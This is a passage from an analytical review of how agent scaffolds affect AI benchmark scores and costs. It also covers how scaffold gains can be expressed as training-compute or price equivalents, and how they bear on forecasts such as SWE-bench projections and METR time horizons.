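| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 and 445 (coding) | 1 to 3 | Mostly under 5 points on the larger set, but up to 14 on the hard one | 1.03 to 4 (money) |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 (command line) | 1 | 2 to 8 points | About 40 (tokens, doubtful) |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 (coding) | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 points | 1.1 and 2 for two models (tokens) |
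| Ben Sghaier | 1 × 35 releases | 50 (coding) | – | No significant gain | Nearly 2 (tokens) |

### Why the results differ

The choice of models and scaffolds largely determines which of them seems to matter more. The variance of the average scores in a grid is the sum of three parts, one for the models, one for the scaffolds and one for the interaction plus any remaining noise. Applying this formula to the published scores of five studies gives the following shares, which may not sum to 100% because of rounding:

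| Share of variance | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Starace, harder questions without crashes | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 94% | 2% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately built different scaffolds, so the scaffold was bound to have the larger effect. They limit their thesis to models of comparable strength, but the 7.8 ratio still depends on how bare they made the minimal scaffold. Liu and Han did nearly the opposite, comparing finished products and using models that ranged from a small Qwen model to Claude Opus 5.5. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared.

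Weak scaffolds explain many of the largest gaps. A scaffold can also score badly because researchers connected it poorly to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a test where a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Developers choosing between products need to know when a scaffold works badly with a certain model, but the gain from fixing such a fault is little evidence of how far good scaffold design can raise a score.

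In Starace's comparison, ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap combines the effect of the tools with that of the loop. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1 point for Opus 4.7. All the models also ran without their built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would normally be. Liu and Han found some evidence that this setting affects how scaffolds compare. When they switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds they tested.

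Small samples can produce false differences and hide real ones. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even 445 tasks do not always give a reliable comparison. In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have counted as statistically significant if the second run had been the only one.

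The kind of task probably also matters. Most of the studies with small gaps use coding tasks, in which every scaffold provides a command line that lets the model do almost anything. Websites have no equally general interface, so the scaffold determines how the model sees a page and what it can click. Guo and colleagues collected published results on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and found that GPT-4o scored between 19.2% and 54.6% in different scaffolds. These are not controlled comparisons, and some of the systems may have used more search or retries.

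Coding scaffolds can also make a large difference when the context window is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Lewis that changed only how the context was managed. With a small window, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. A model with room for the whole history would benefit less.

### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar accuracy can have very different running costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

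Much of the cost comes from text that the model reads again at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take P tokens, each step adds h tokens to the history and the run has n steps, the model reads about

nP + h × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens, as long as the scaffold doesn't shorten the history. P is 16,600 in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code 104. If each step added 1,000 tokens in both, mini-SWE-agent would read 10.0 million tokens and Claude Code 7.1 million. In the actual runs, too, the scaffold with the shortest instructions used the most tokens.

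Failed runs are another large expense. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-Next used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent, where it often got stuck, compared with 9.5 million in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping hopeless runs earlier could save a lot of money without changing the score.

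Some reported cost differences are less reliable. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold, but Goose's count works out at only 550 to 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent sends 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step, before any history, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the text that is sent to the model again each turn. OpenCode and OpenHands, which report tokens in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The first version of *Harness or Model?* (2026) made a similar mistake by applying one scaffold's way of counting stored text to all three scaffolds, and a later review found that its cost conclusions depended on this mistake.

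A scaffold that uses more tokens sometimes exceeds the time limit less often. In the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 logs that Guo and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.6 had a median input of 755,000 tokens in Meta-Harness and 79,400 in a simpler scaffold called Terminus 2. It exceeded the time limit in 7.9% of the Meta-Harness runs, compared with 18.2% of the Terminus 2 runs.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

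If training teaches models to plan and recover from errors by themselves, the scaffold should matter less as they improve, and several of these results fit that pattern. Zhao and colleagues' small models had scores that differed by up to 41 points between agent loops, whereas Claude Opus 5.5's scores stayed within about 2 points in Liu and Han's larger test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* also reports an experiment on four open models in which a planning step made the weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced the cost of running the stronger ones. According to Liu and Han, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that capable models do as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

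Stronger models seem less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but high scores exaggerate the difference. In Dan and colleagues' test, the gap between scaffolds was 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, and 1.7 points for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a gap in points. In log-odds, the two gaps are much closer, at 0.72 and 0.57. On the 51 hardest tasks, where scores had more room to vary, the gap was 11 tasks for Inkling, 4 for Kimi K3 and 1 for GLM-5.3. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

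Results on public leaderboards are less consistent. In the WebArena results that Guo and colleagues collected, the spread between scaffolds is 7 points for GPT-3.5, 35 for the newer GPT-4o and 20 for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, both the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the leading Gemini 3.1 Pro have spreads above 20 points. The spread also tends to grow as more people try a model in new scaffolds, so it is a poor measure of the model's sensitivity to them.

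Starace tested the question directly and rejected the prediction that stronger models would have smaller gaps. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap did fall with strength among Anthropic's models, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions it did not. The last column of this table compares only the two scaffolds that had the same tools:

| Gap on the harder questions, without crashed runs | All three scaffolds | Same tools |
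|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 points | 26.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

When the tools are the same, the gap shrinks sharply from Haiku to Opus. The evidence against the prediction therefore depends on the ReAct runs, which used different tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception, since it scored 11 points higher when it wrote a complete plan first than with the planner, actor and rater.

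Moving from ReAct to the planner, actor and rater added 0.8 to Haiku's log-odds, 1.0 to Sonnet's and 1.4 to Opus's. A stronger model may need less help organising its work but gain more from a good search tool. However, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less from the same change. Each model used its own company's search service where one was available, so the pattern among the Claude models could also reflect how well Anthropic's search worked compared with the browser.

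## Expressing a scaffold's gain as extra training compute

A search tool might add 20 points on one benchmark and a verifier 10 points on another. Neither percentage points nor log-odds show which gain is bigger, because some benchmarks are much harder to improve on than others. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The paper's estimates for single techniques mostly fall between 5 and 30, but they are rough, and multiplying them together gives absurd results.

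### How the calculation works

1. Measure the score p of a plain model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C that also uses the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to score p*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, C′ / C.

All the models should make the best possible use of their training compute, with a sensible balance between model size and amount of text.

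Step 3 is the hard one, since hardly anyone trains a series of large models just to find C′. Suppose a developer has three plain models and tries a technique on the smallest (the scores are invented):

| Training compute | Plain | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 30% | 50% |
| 10 units | 45% | – |
| 100 units | 60% | – |

The enhanced small model scores 5 points above the plain 10-unit model and below the plain 100-unit model, so the gain is between 10 and 100. If plain scores rise by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, C′ is 10^(1 + 5/15), or about 22 units. Without the 100-unit model, the developer could say only that the gain is above 10, and that lower bound depends on which models it trained.

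Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so many of their estimates are lower bounds of this kind. They put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at more than 9 times because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chain of thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without it, and 540/62 is about 9. Extrapolating from both models' scores without chain of thought would give a gain of about 200 times if percentage scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, or about 66 times if their log-odds do.

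### Estimates for models of 2020–2023

The review sorts techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding (in the narrow sense of programs that organise a model's reasoning), solution choice and data. Data techniques produce better material for fine-tuning, so they change the model itself. These are some of the main estimates:

| Technique | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
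|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Above 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS | Scaffolding | Above 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Solution choice | Above 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
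| Carefully cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on science, above 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Data | Above 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

The underlying experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers now train models to reason and call tools, so the same techniques would add much less to current models.

The LATS estimate shows how fragile these bounds can be. It relies on GPT-3.5 with LATS, the tree-search agent, beating plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, and on outside estimates that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. But *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024) lists published HumanEval scores of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87% for plain GPT-4. It puts GPT-3.5 with LATS at 86.9% (the LATS results quoted earlier give 83.8%), so the bound fails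 if GPT-4's highest score is right. Davidson and colleagues also underestimated the compute needed to run LATS. They counted 40 programs with two model calls each, or 80 calls, whereas the developers of LATS told Lifland and colleagues that the true multiple was about 168.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from LATS on HotPotQA was equivalent to increasing training compute about 400-fold. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, and LATS scored 39 points higher than the simpler ReAct loop, so they calculated 10^(39/15), which treats every 15 points as a tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same method would have given about 90.

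### When the number misleads

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that a technique is good, or that extra training did little for the plain model. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made the plain model easy to beat. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for chain of thought, using results that Lanham and colleagues had published for better-trained models. The gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the difference from the PaLM estimate comes from the tasks, since these seven involve little mathematics. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would normally indicate serious harm. The formula failed because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without chain of thought.

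The gain from many agent scaffolds can't be expressed as extra training compute. A model with no browser can't book a flight, however much compute went into its training, and Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for most agent scaffolds for this reason. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) finds a similar limit in theory. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that no model limited to a short chain of thought can solve, so there is no C′ to estimate. In the paper's experiments, models trained to do without a scaffold stayed behind scaffolded models of the same size, though larger ones could narrow or close the gap.

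The gain also depends on the size of the model. Suppose plain models score 20%, 40% and 60% with 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute, while enhanced ones score 30% with 1 unit and 60% with 10. The enhanced 10-unit model matches a plain model with 10 times its compute, but the enhanced 1-unit model matches one with only 3.2 times its compute. These figures compare models at a fixed compute, and fixing the score instead gives a different gain. An enhanced model needs about 2.2 units to match the plain 10-unit model's 40%, so the technique reduces the compute needed for that score by a factor of 4.6 rather than 10. The two measures agree only if the technique shifts the whole curve of score against compute by the same factor, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some of the most important advances in model design made the curve steeper instead. Chain of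 thought did something similar in PaLM, where it slightly lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score.

Controlled experiments would remove some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one in which researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without certain changes to its design and training, then compared the compute needed to predict text equally well. A similar experiment for scaffolds, however, would require training plain models large enough to attempt agent tasks.

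Even an accurate figure applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. More training compute improves a model at almost everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. A calculator that matches the effect of 20 times the training compute on one benchmark is therefore much less useful overall than that much compute. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is an extreme case because it is based on how often people preferred the model's responses, and its developers had trained it to produce responses people prefer.

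### Why separate gains should not be multiplied

Multiplying the bounds for Toolformer, solved examples, chain of thought and a verifier gives 20 × 26 × 9 × 26, or about 120,000. Training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If the gains combined this way, GPT-3 with all four techniques would match a plain model trained with nearly 2,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is very implausible.

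One reason is that techniques often fix the same mistakes. If a calculator and a verifier each correct 20 of a model's wrong answers, and 15 of those are the same, together they correct 25, not 40. The four estimates also come from different models and benchmarks, and the chain-of-thought prompts in the PaLM experiments already contained solved examples.

There is little direct evidence on how gains combine. Davidson and colleagues reproduce results from DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, whose developers added six techniques one after another. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six additions lowered the score, though the smallest drops may be noise. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues put the gain on HotPotQA at about 4 for ReAct alone, about 400 for LATS alone, and about 1,850 for the two combined, slightly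 more than the product. All three numbers rely on the same two-model trend as the 400 above, so they are weak evidence that the gains multiply.

Lifland and colleagues, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, wanted to know how fast the total gain from such techniques grows. They first guessed what each technique would be worth on an "average task", and discounted techniques that overlap within a category. This left five category totals: 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With the totals sorted from largest to smallest, their formula is

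total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴),

where M expresses how well the categories combine. At M = 1, the gains simply multiply, to about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, which gives about 45,000. Values of 0.3 and 0.8, which they also consider defensible, give about 1,200 and 2.4 million. Their data cannot settle which value is right.

Lifland and colleagues' central estimate is that the total grew about tenfold a year, with a range of 4 to 40 for different values of M. They ask readers not to take this too seriously. That seems right, because later techniques often used more inference compute than earlier ones, so part of the trend reflects the extra compute, and the list omits techniques whose gain nobody could calculate. They also expect a limit to how much techniques can improve a model. For example, no technique is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at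 competitive programming. They recommend experiments that combine techniques on a fixed model, and they would rather forecast scores directly than convert them to compute.

### The gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same measure to reasoning models, which are trained to produce chains of thought without being prompted to. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against their training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the gains ranged from a factor of 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

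The model pairings are partly guesswork. The Anthropic comparison assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and o3 may not be based on GPT-4o. In the Anthropic pair, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The gain therefore depends on how long the evaluator lets the model think.

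The gain also varies by task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. A single figure may also soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds, on three of four measures, that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in capabilities and progress two to three times as fast as before.

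### Price as an alternative unit

A scaffold can also be valued by how much it lowers the cost of reaching a given score. This saving can be compared with the general fall in that cost over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fall from benchmark results and the token prices of the cheapest providers between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA and 12 on competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified the central estimate is also about 5, but the data are too sparse to rule out that the cost didn't fall at all.

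Prices fall partly because chips improve and companies compete. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the analysis used only models that anyone can download and run, which leaves less room for profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware costs. The remaining price decline was about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate at which pretraining has become more efficient, although the 90% interval on GPQA runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

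If one scaffold reaches the same score as another at 1/k of the cost, and prices fall by a factor of r a year, the saving is worth

log k / log r years of progress.

Gundlach and colleagues equated the 100-fold saving they found on the agent leaderboard with two years of progress, taking r as 10. They call that rate algorithmic progress, but *The Price of Progress* attributes only a factor of about 3 to algorithms. The choice matters a good deal:

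| Annual price fall used | Factor | Value of a 100-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| The round figure in the leaderboard analysis | 10 | 2.0 years |
| GPQA, best-value models | 5.3 | 2.8 years |
| GPQA, algorithms only | 3.2 | 3.9 years |
| GPQA, highest-scoring group of models | 31 | 1.3 years |
| GPQA, lowest-scoring group of models | 1.7 | 8.7 years |

Most choices between good scaffolds involve much smaller savings. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports, as Liu and Han do, that coding scaffolds differ more in cost than in accuracy. The largest cost ratio that Liu and Han found for one model was about 4. If costs fall tenfold a year, that saving equals seven months of decline, provided the two scaffolds are equally accurate.

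Compute-equivalent gain measures the training compute that a technique replaces, but leaves out the compute needed to run it. Price per answer includes the running cost but leaves out the training, so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technique. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier matched a model that took over 26 times as much compute to train, but each of its answers took about seven times as much compute as one from the larger model. The verifier is therefore a large gain for someone who can't afford to train the larger model, but a loss for someone who already has access to both and pays for each answer. For agents, price has the practical advantage that it can be used to compare two scaffolds on a task that a plain model could never attempt, provided that both reach the same score.

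## Scaffolding in forecasts of AI capability

Anyone who forecasts what AI systems will be able to do next year has to assume something about next year's scaffolds. Forecasters can extrapolate from the best score reported at each date, a trend that already includes improvements in scaffolds. They can instead extrapolate from a series of models tested in one fixed scaffold, which leaves those improvements out. Or they can forecast the models and add a separate allowance for how much people will improve each one's performance after its release.

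A trend in best scores already includes gains from better scaffolds, so adding an allowance for scaffolds counts those gains twice. Suppose the length of task that the best systems can complete grows fourfold a year, with better models contributing a factor of 3 and better scaffolds a factor of 1.33. After three years, the best systems can complete tasks 4³ = 64 times as long. A forecaster who multiplies the fourfold trend by another 1.33 a year for scaffolds would predict tasks about 150 times as long. Multiplying by 1.33 is correct if the forecaster starts from the threefold trend, measured with a fixed scaffold, but only if scaffold gains keep building up from one model to the next. They often don't, because developers train later models to do what earlier scaffolds did.

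### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best systems. They first compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either a model's release date or its training compute. The other four go through an intermediate measure of general ability. One such measure is PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. If x is the release date, z the rating and y the benchmark score, the two steps are

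z = cx + d and y = σ(ez + f),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

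| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The forecast uses release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because nearly all the leading models had Elo ratings but many lacked the scores needed to calculate PC-1. Some of the test periods covered only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast 11 months ahead.

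The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. In this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. These results came from many scaffolds, so the forecast's trend includes improvements that developers made to them.

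| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February |
| Best systems, January 2026 | 87% | About 81% in February |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | By 1 September 2026 |
| Best systems reach 90% | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | By 1 September 2026 |

The 76.8% is Claude Opus 4.5's score in the benchmark's own run with mini-SWE-agent, reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). For the best systems, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A more elaborate scaffold may have scored slightly higher, which would bring the result closer to the forecast. By September, ten models had passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast.

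The forecast for the best systems was about 6 points too high, while the one for a simple scaffold was 23 points too low. The comparison isn't exact, because mini-SWE-agent allows longer runs than the scaffold in the forecast, but a message limit is unlikely to explain most of a 23-point miss. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted almost everything to models that predated reasoning training, and that such training might make progress faster than they predicted. Chat ratings may also not have reflected much of the gains from training models to act as agents.

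Forecasters expected the choice of scaffold to be worth 33 points in January 2026, but it was worth far less. Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 80.8% in the published result, and some of that 5-point gap may come from a higher reasoning setting. In log-odds, the gap was 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.3 for Opus 4.6, so high scores alone don't explain the shrinkage. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's log-odds gain to Opus 4.6's score with mini-SWE-agent would have given a prediction of 91%.

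A scaffold that is meant to stay fixed can also change. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and shows only the new results by default. Anyone who combined the old and new results into one trend would see a jump caused by the upgrade rather than by better models.

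The benchmark is still not a good measure of useful work. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the patches by recent agents that passed the benchmark's tests. But the forecasts were about scores, so it is fair to judge them by scores.

### METR's time horizons

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon partly to avoid this. They timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted

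chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Like a benchmark score, a time horizon depends on the scaffold as well as the model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most early models ran in the same METR scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's first reasoning models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR now chooses a scaffold for each model after trying the model on a small set of development tasks. METR then fixes spurious failures and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. The trend therefore includes some scaffold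 improvement, though probably not much, since Claude Code and Codex did not significantly beat METR's own scaffolds.

A measured horizon is best treated as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve, and Kwa and colleagues list better elicitation as future work. This matters less for the trend than it might seem. If better scaffolds would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor k, the growth rate stays the same and each milestone arrives earlier by

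T × log₂ k,

where T is the doubling time. A scaffold that doubles the horizon brings milestones forward by one doubling time. Only a gap that widens or narrows over time changes the rate.

The doubling time has shortened. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months in November, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year and would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027. The seven-month doubling time in the original paper pointed to mid-2029. If a better scaffold could already double the horizon, the date would move from September 2027 to May or June, a much smaller change than updating the doubling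 time makes.

Some of the speed-up probably comes from training that replaced parts of scaffolds. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that repeating unsuccessful actions caused 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 GPT-4 model, but only 2 of 32 by o1. A scaffold that detects repetition would have had far fewer failures to prevent with o1.

METR puts the error bars on its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, a far bigger difference than good scaffolds usually make. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from company data that real work is messier still. It reports that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR's trend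 is therefore better evidence about well-specified software tasks than about jobs.

### A model that predicts a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue that growth might soon level off. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

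They then proposed a model with separate curves for two sources of progress:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability added by reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models that don't use reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves. Because the model multiplies them, reasoning can keep the total growing quickly after base ability begins to level off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

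This is a plausible account of how one technique can take over from another, but METR's objection to such fits is strong. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential early on, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. When fitting the single curve, Ge and colleagues also measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR measures them in its logarithm. Missing GPT-2's two-second horizon entirely therefore adds almost nothing to the total error, and the last few models largely determine the result.

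Later measurements rule out the single curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, two months after the fitted inflection, so a curve that passes near that point must level off below about five hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, the most METR's tasks could measure at the time.

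The two-part model also forecast poorly, as did the trend it was meant to challenge. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives just under seven hours by July 2026, less than half of what Mythos Preview had already reached. The later flattening that the two-part model predicted doesn't appear in METR's November estimate. The direction is clear, although the exact levels aren't comparable because METR has changed its tasks since 2025.

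Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

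These results count against the fitted dates more than against the general idea. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-shaped curves keeps growing until the last one levels off, and they say that a new breakthrough could extend the growth. A defender could attribute the progress of 2026 to a third curve. But a model that can add a curve after every failed prediction is of little use for forecasting, unless someone can tell in advance when the breakthroughs will stop. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) made a similar prediction, that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. The trend hadn't slowed by November 2026, but the prediction remains open.

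### Unused capability in released models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that simple obstacles keep models from using abilities they have. He called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". His examples include chain of thought, tools, scaffolds, longer context windows and training on human feedback. He counted unhobbling as a driver of progress alongside training compute and more efficient algorithms, and expected it to turn chatbots into agents that work much like remote colleagues.

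Reasoning models and coding agents have since confirmed much of this. But most of the gain came from further training by developers, which is evidence that a company can improve its next release, but not that users can get the same gain from the current one. Forecasters also risk counting gains from unhobbling twice. Scores for past models already include the effects of the chain-of-thought prompts, tools and training available at the time, so a forecaster who extrapolates those scores should add only the gains from unhobbling that exceed the past rate.

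People who worry about AI safety disagree about how much unused capability, or "overhang", released models still have. Those who think the overhang is large point out that most of what GPT-3 could do was unknown when it came out, that companies then moved on to the next model instead of studying the current one, and that users still get large improvements from an hour of work on a prompt. People tend to assume there are no undiscovered abilities because nobody can list them. Some also expect elicitation methods to work less well on more advanced models, perhaps gradually enough that evaluators wouldn't notice.

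Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning now does much of this elicitation automatically, at least on tasks like those in training. When current models fail to fix a difficult bug, the cause often seems to be weak reasoning that no prompt would correct. Spending far more on inference compute might show what models will do cheaply in six to twelve months, but few people would pay that much. If an expert has to write detailed instructions for each task, part of the ability belongs to the expert.

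One way to test the disagreement is to compare an old model using the best available scaffold with a new model using a simple one. In late 2024, the best public scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored about 67% with little more than a command line. Waiting about five months for a new model thus helped more than the best scaffold work of the time. In METR's comparison of GPT-4 versions, OpenAI's further training also improved performance far more than METR's scaffolds did.

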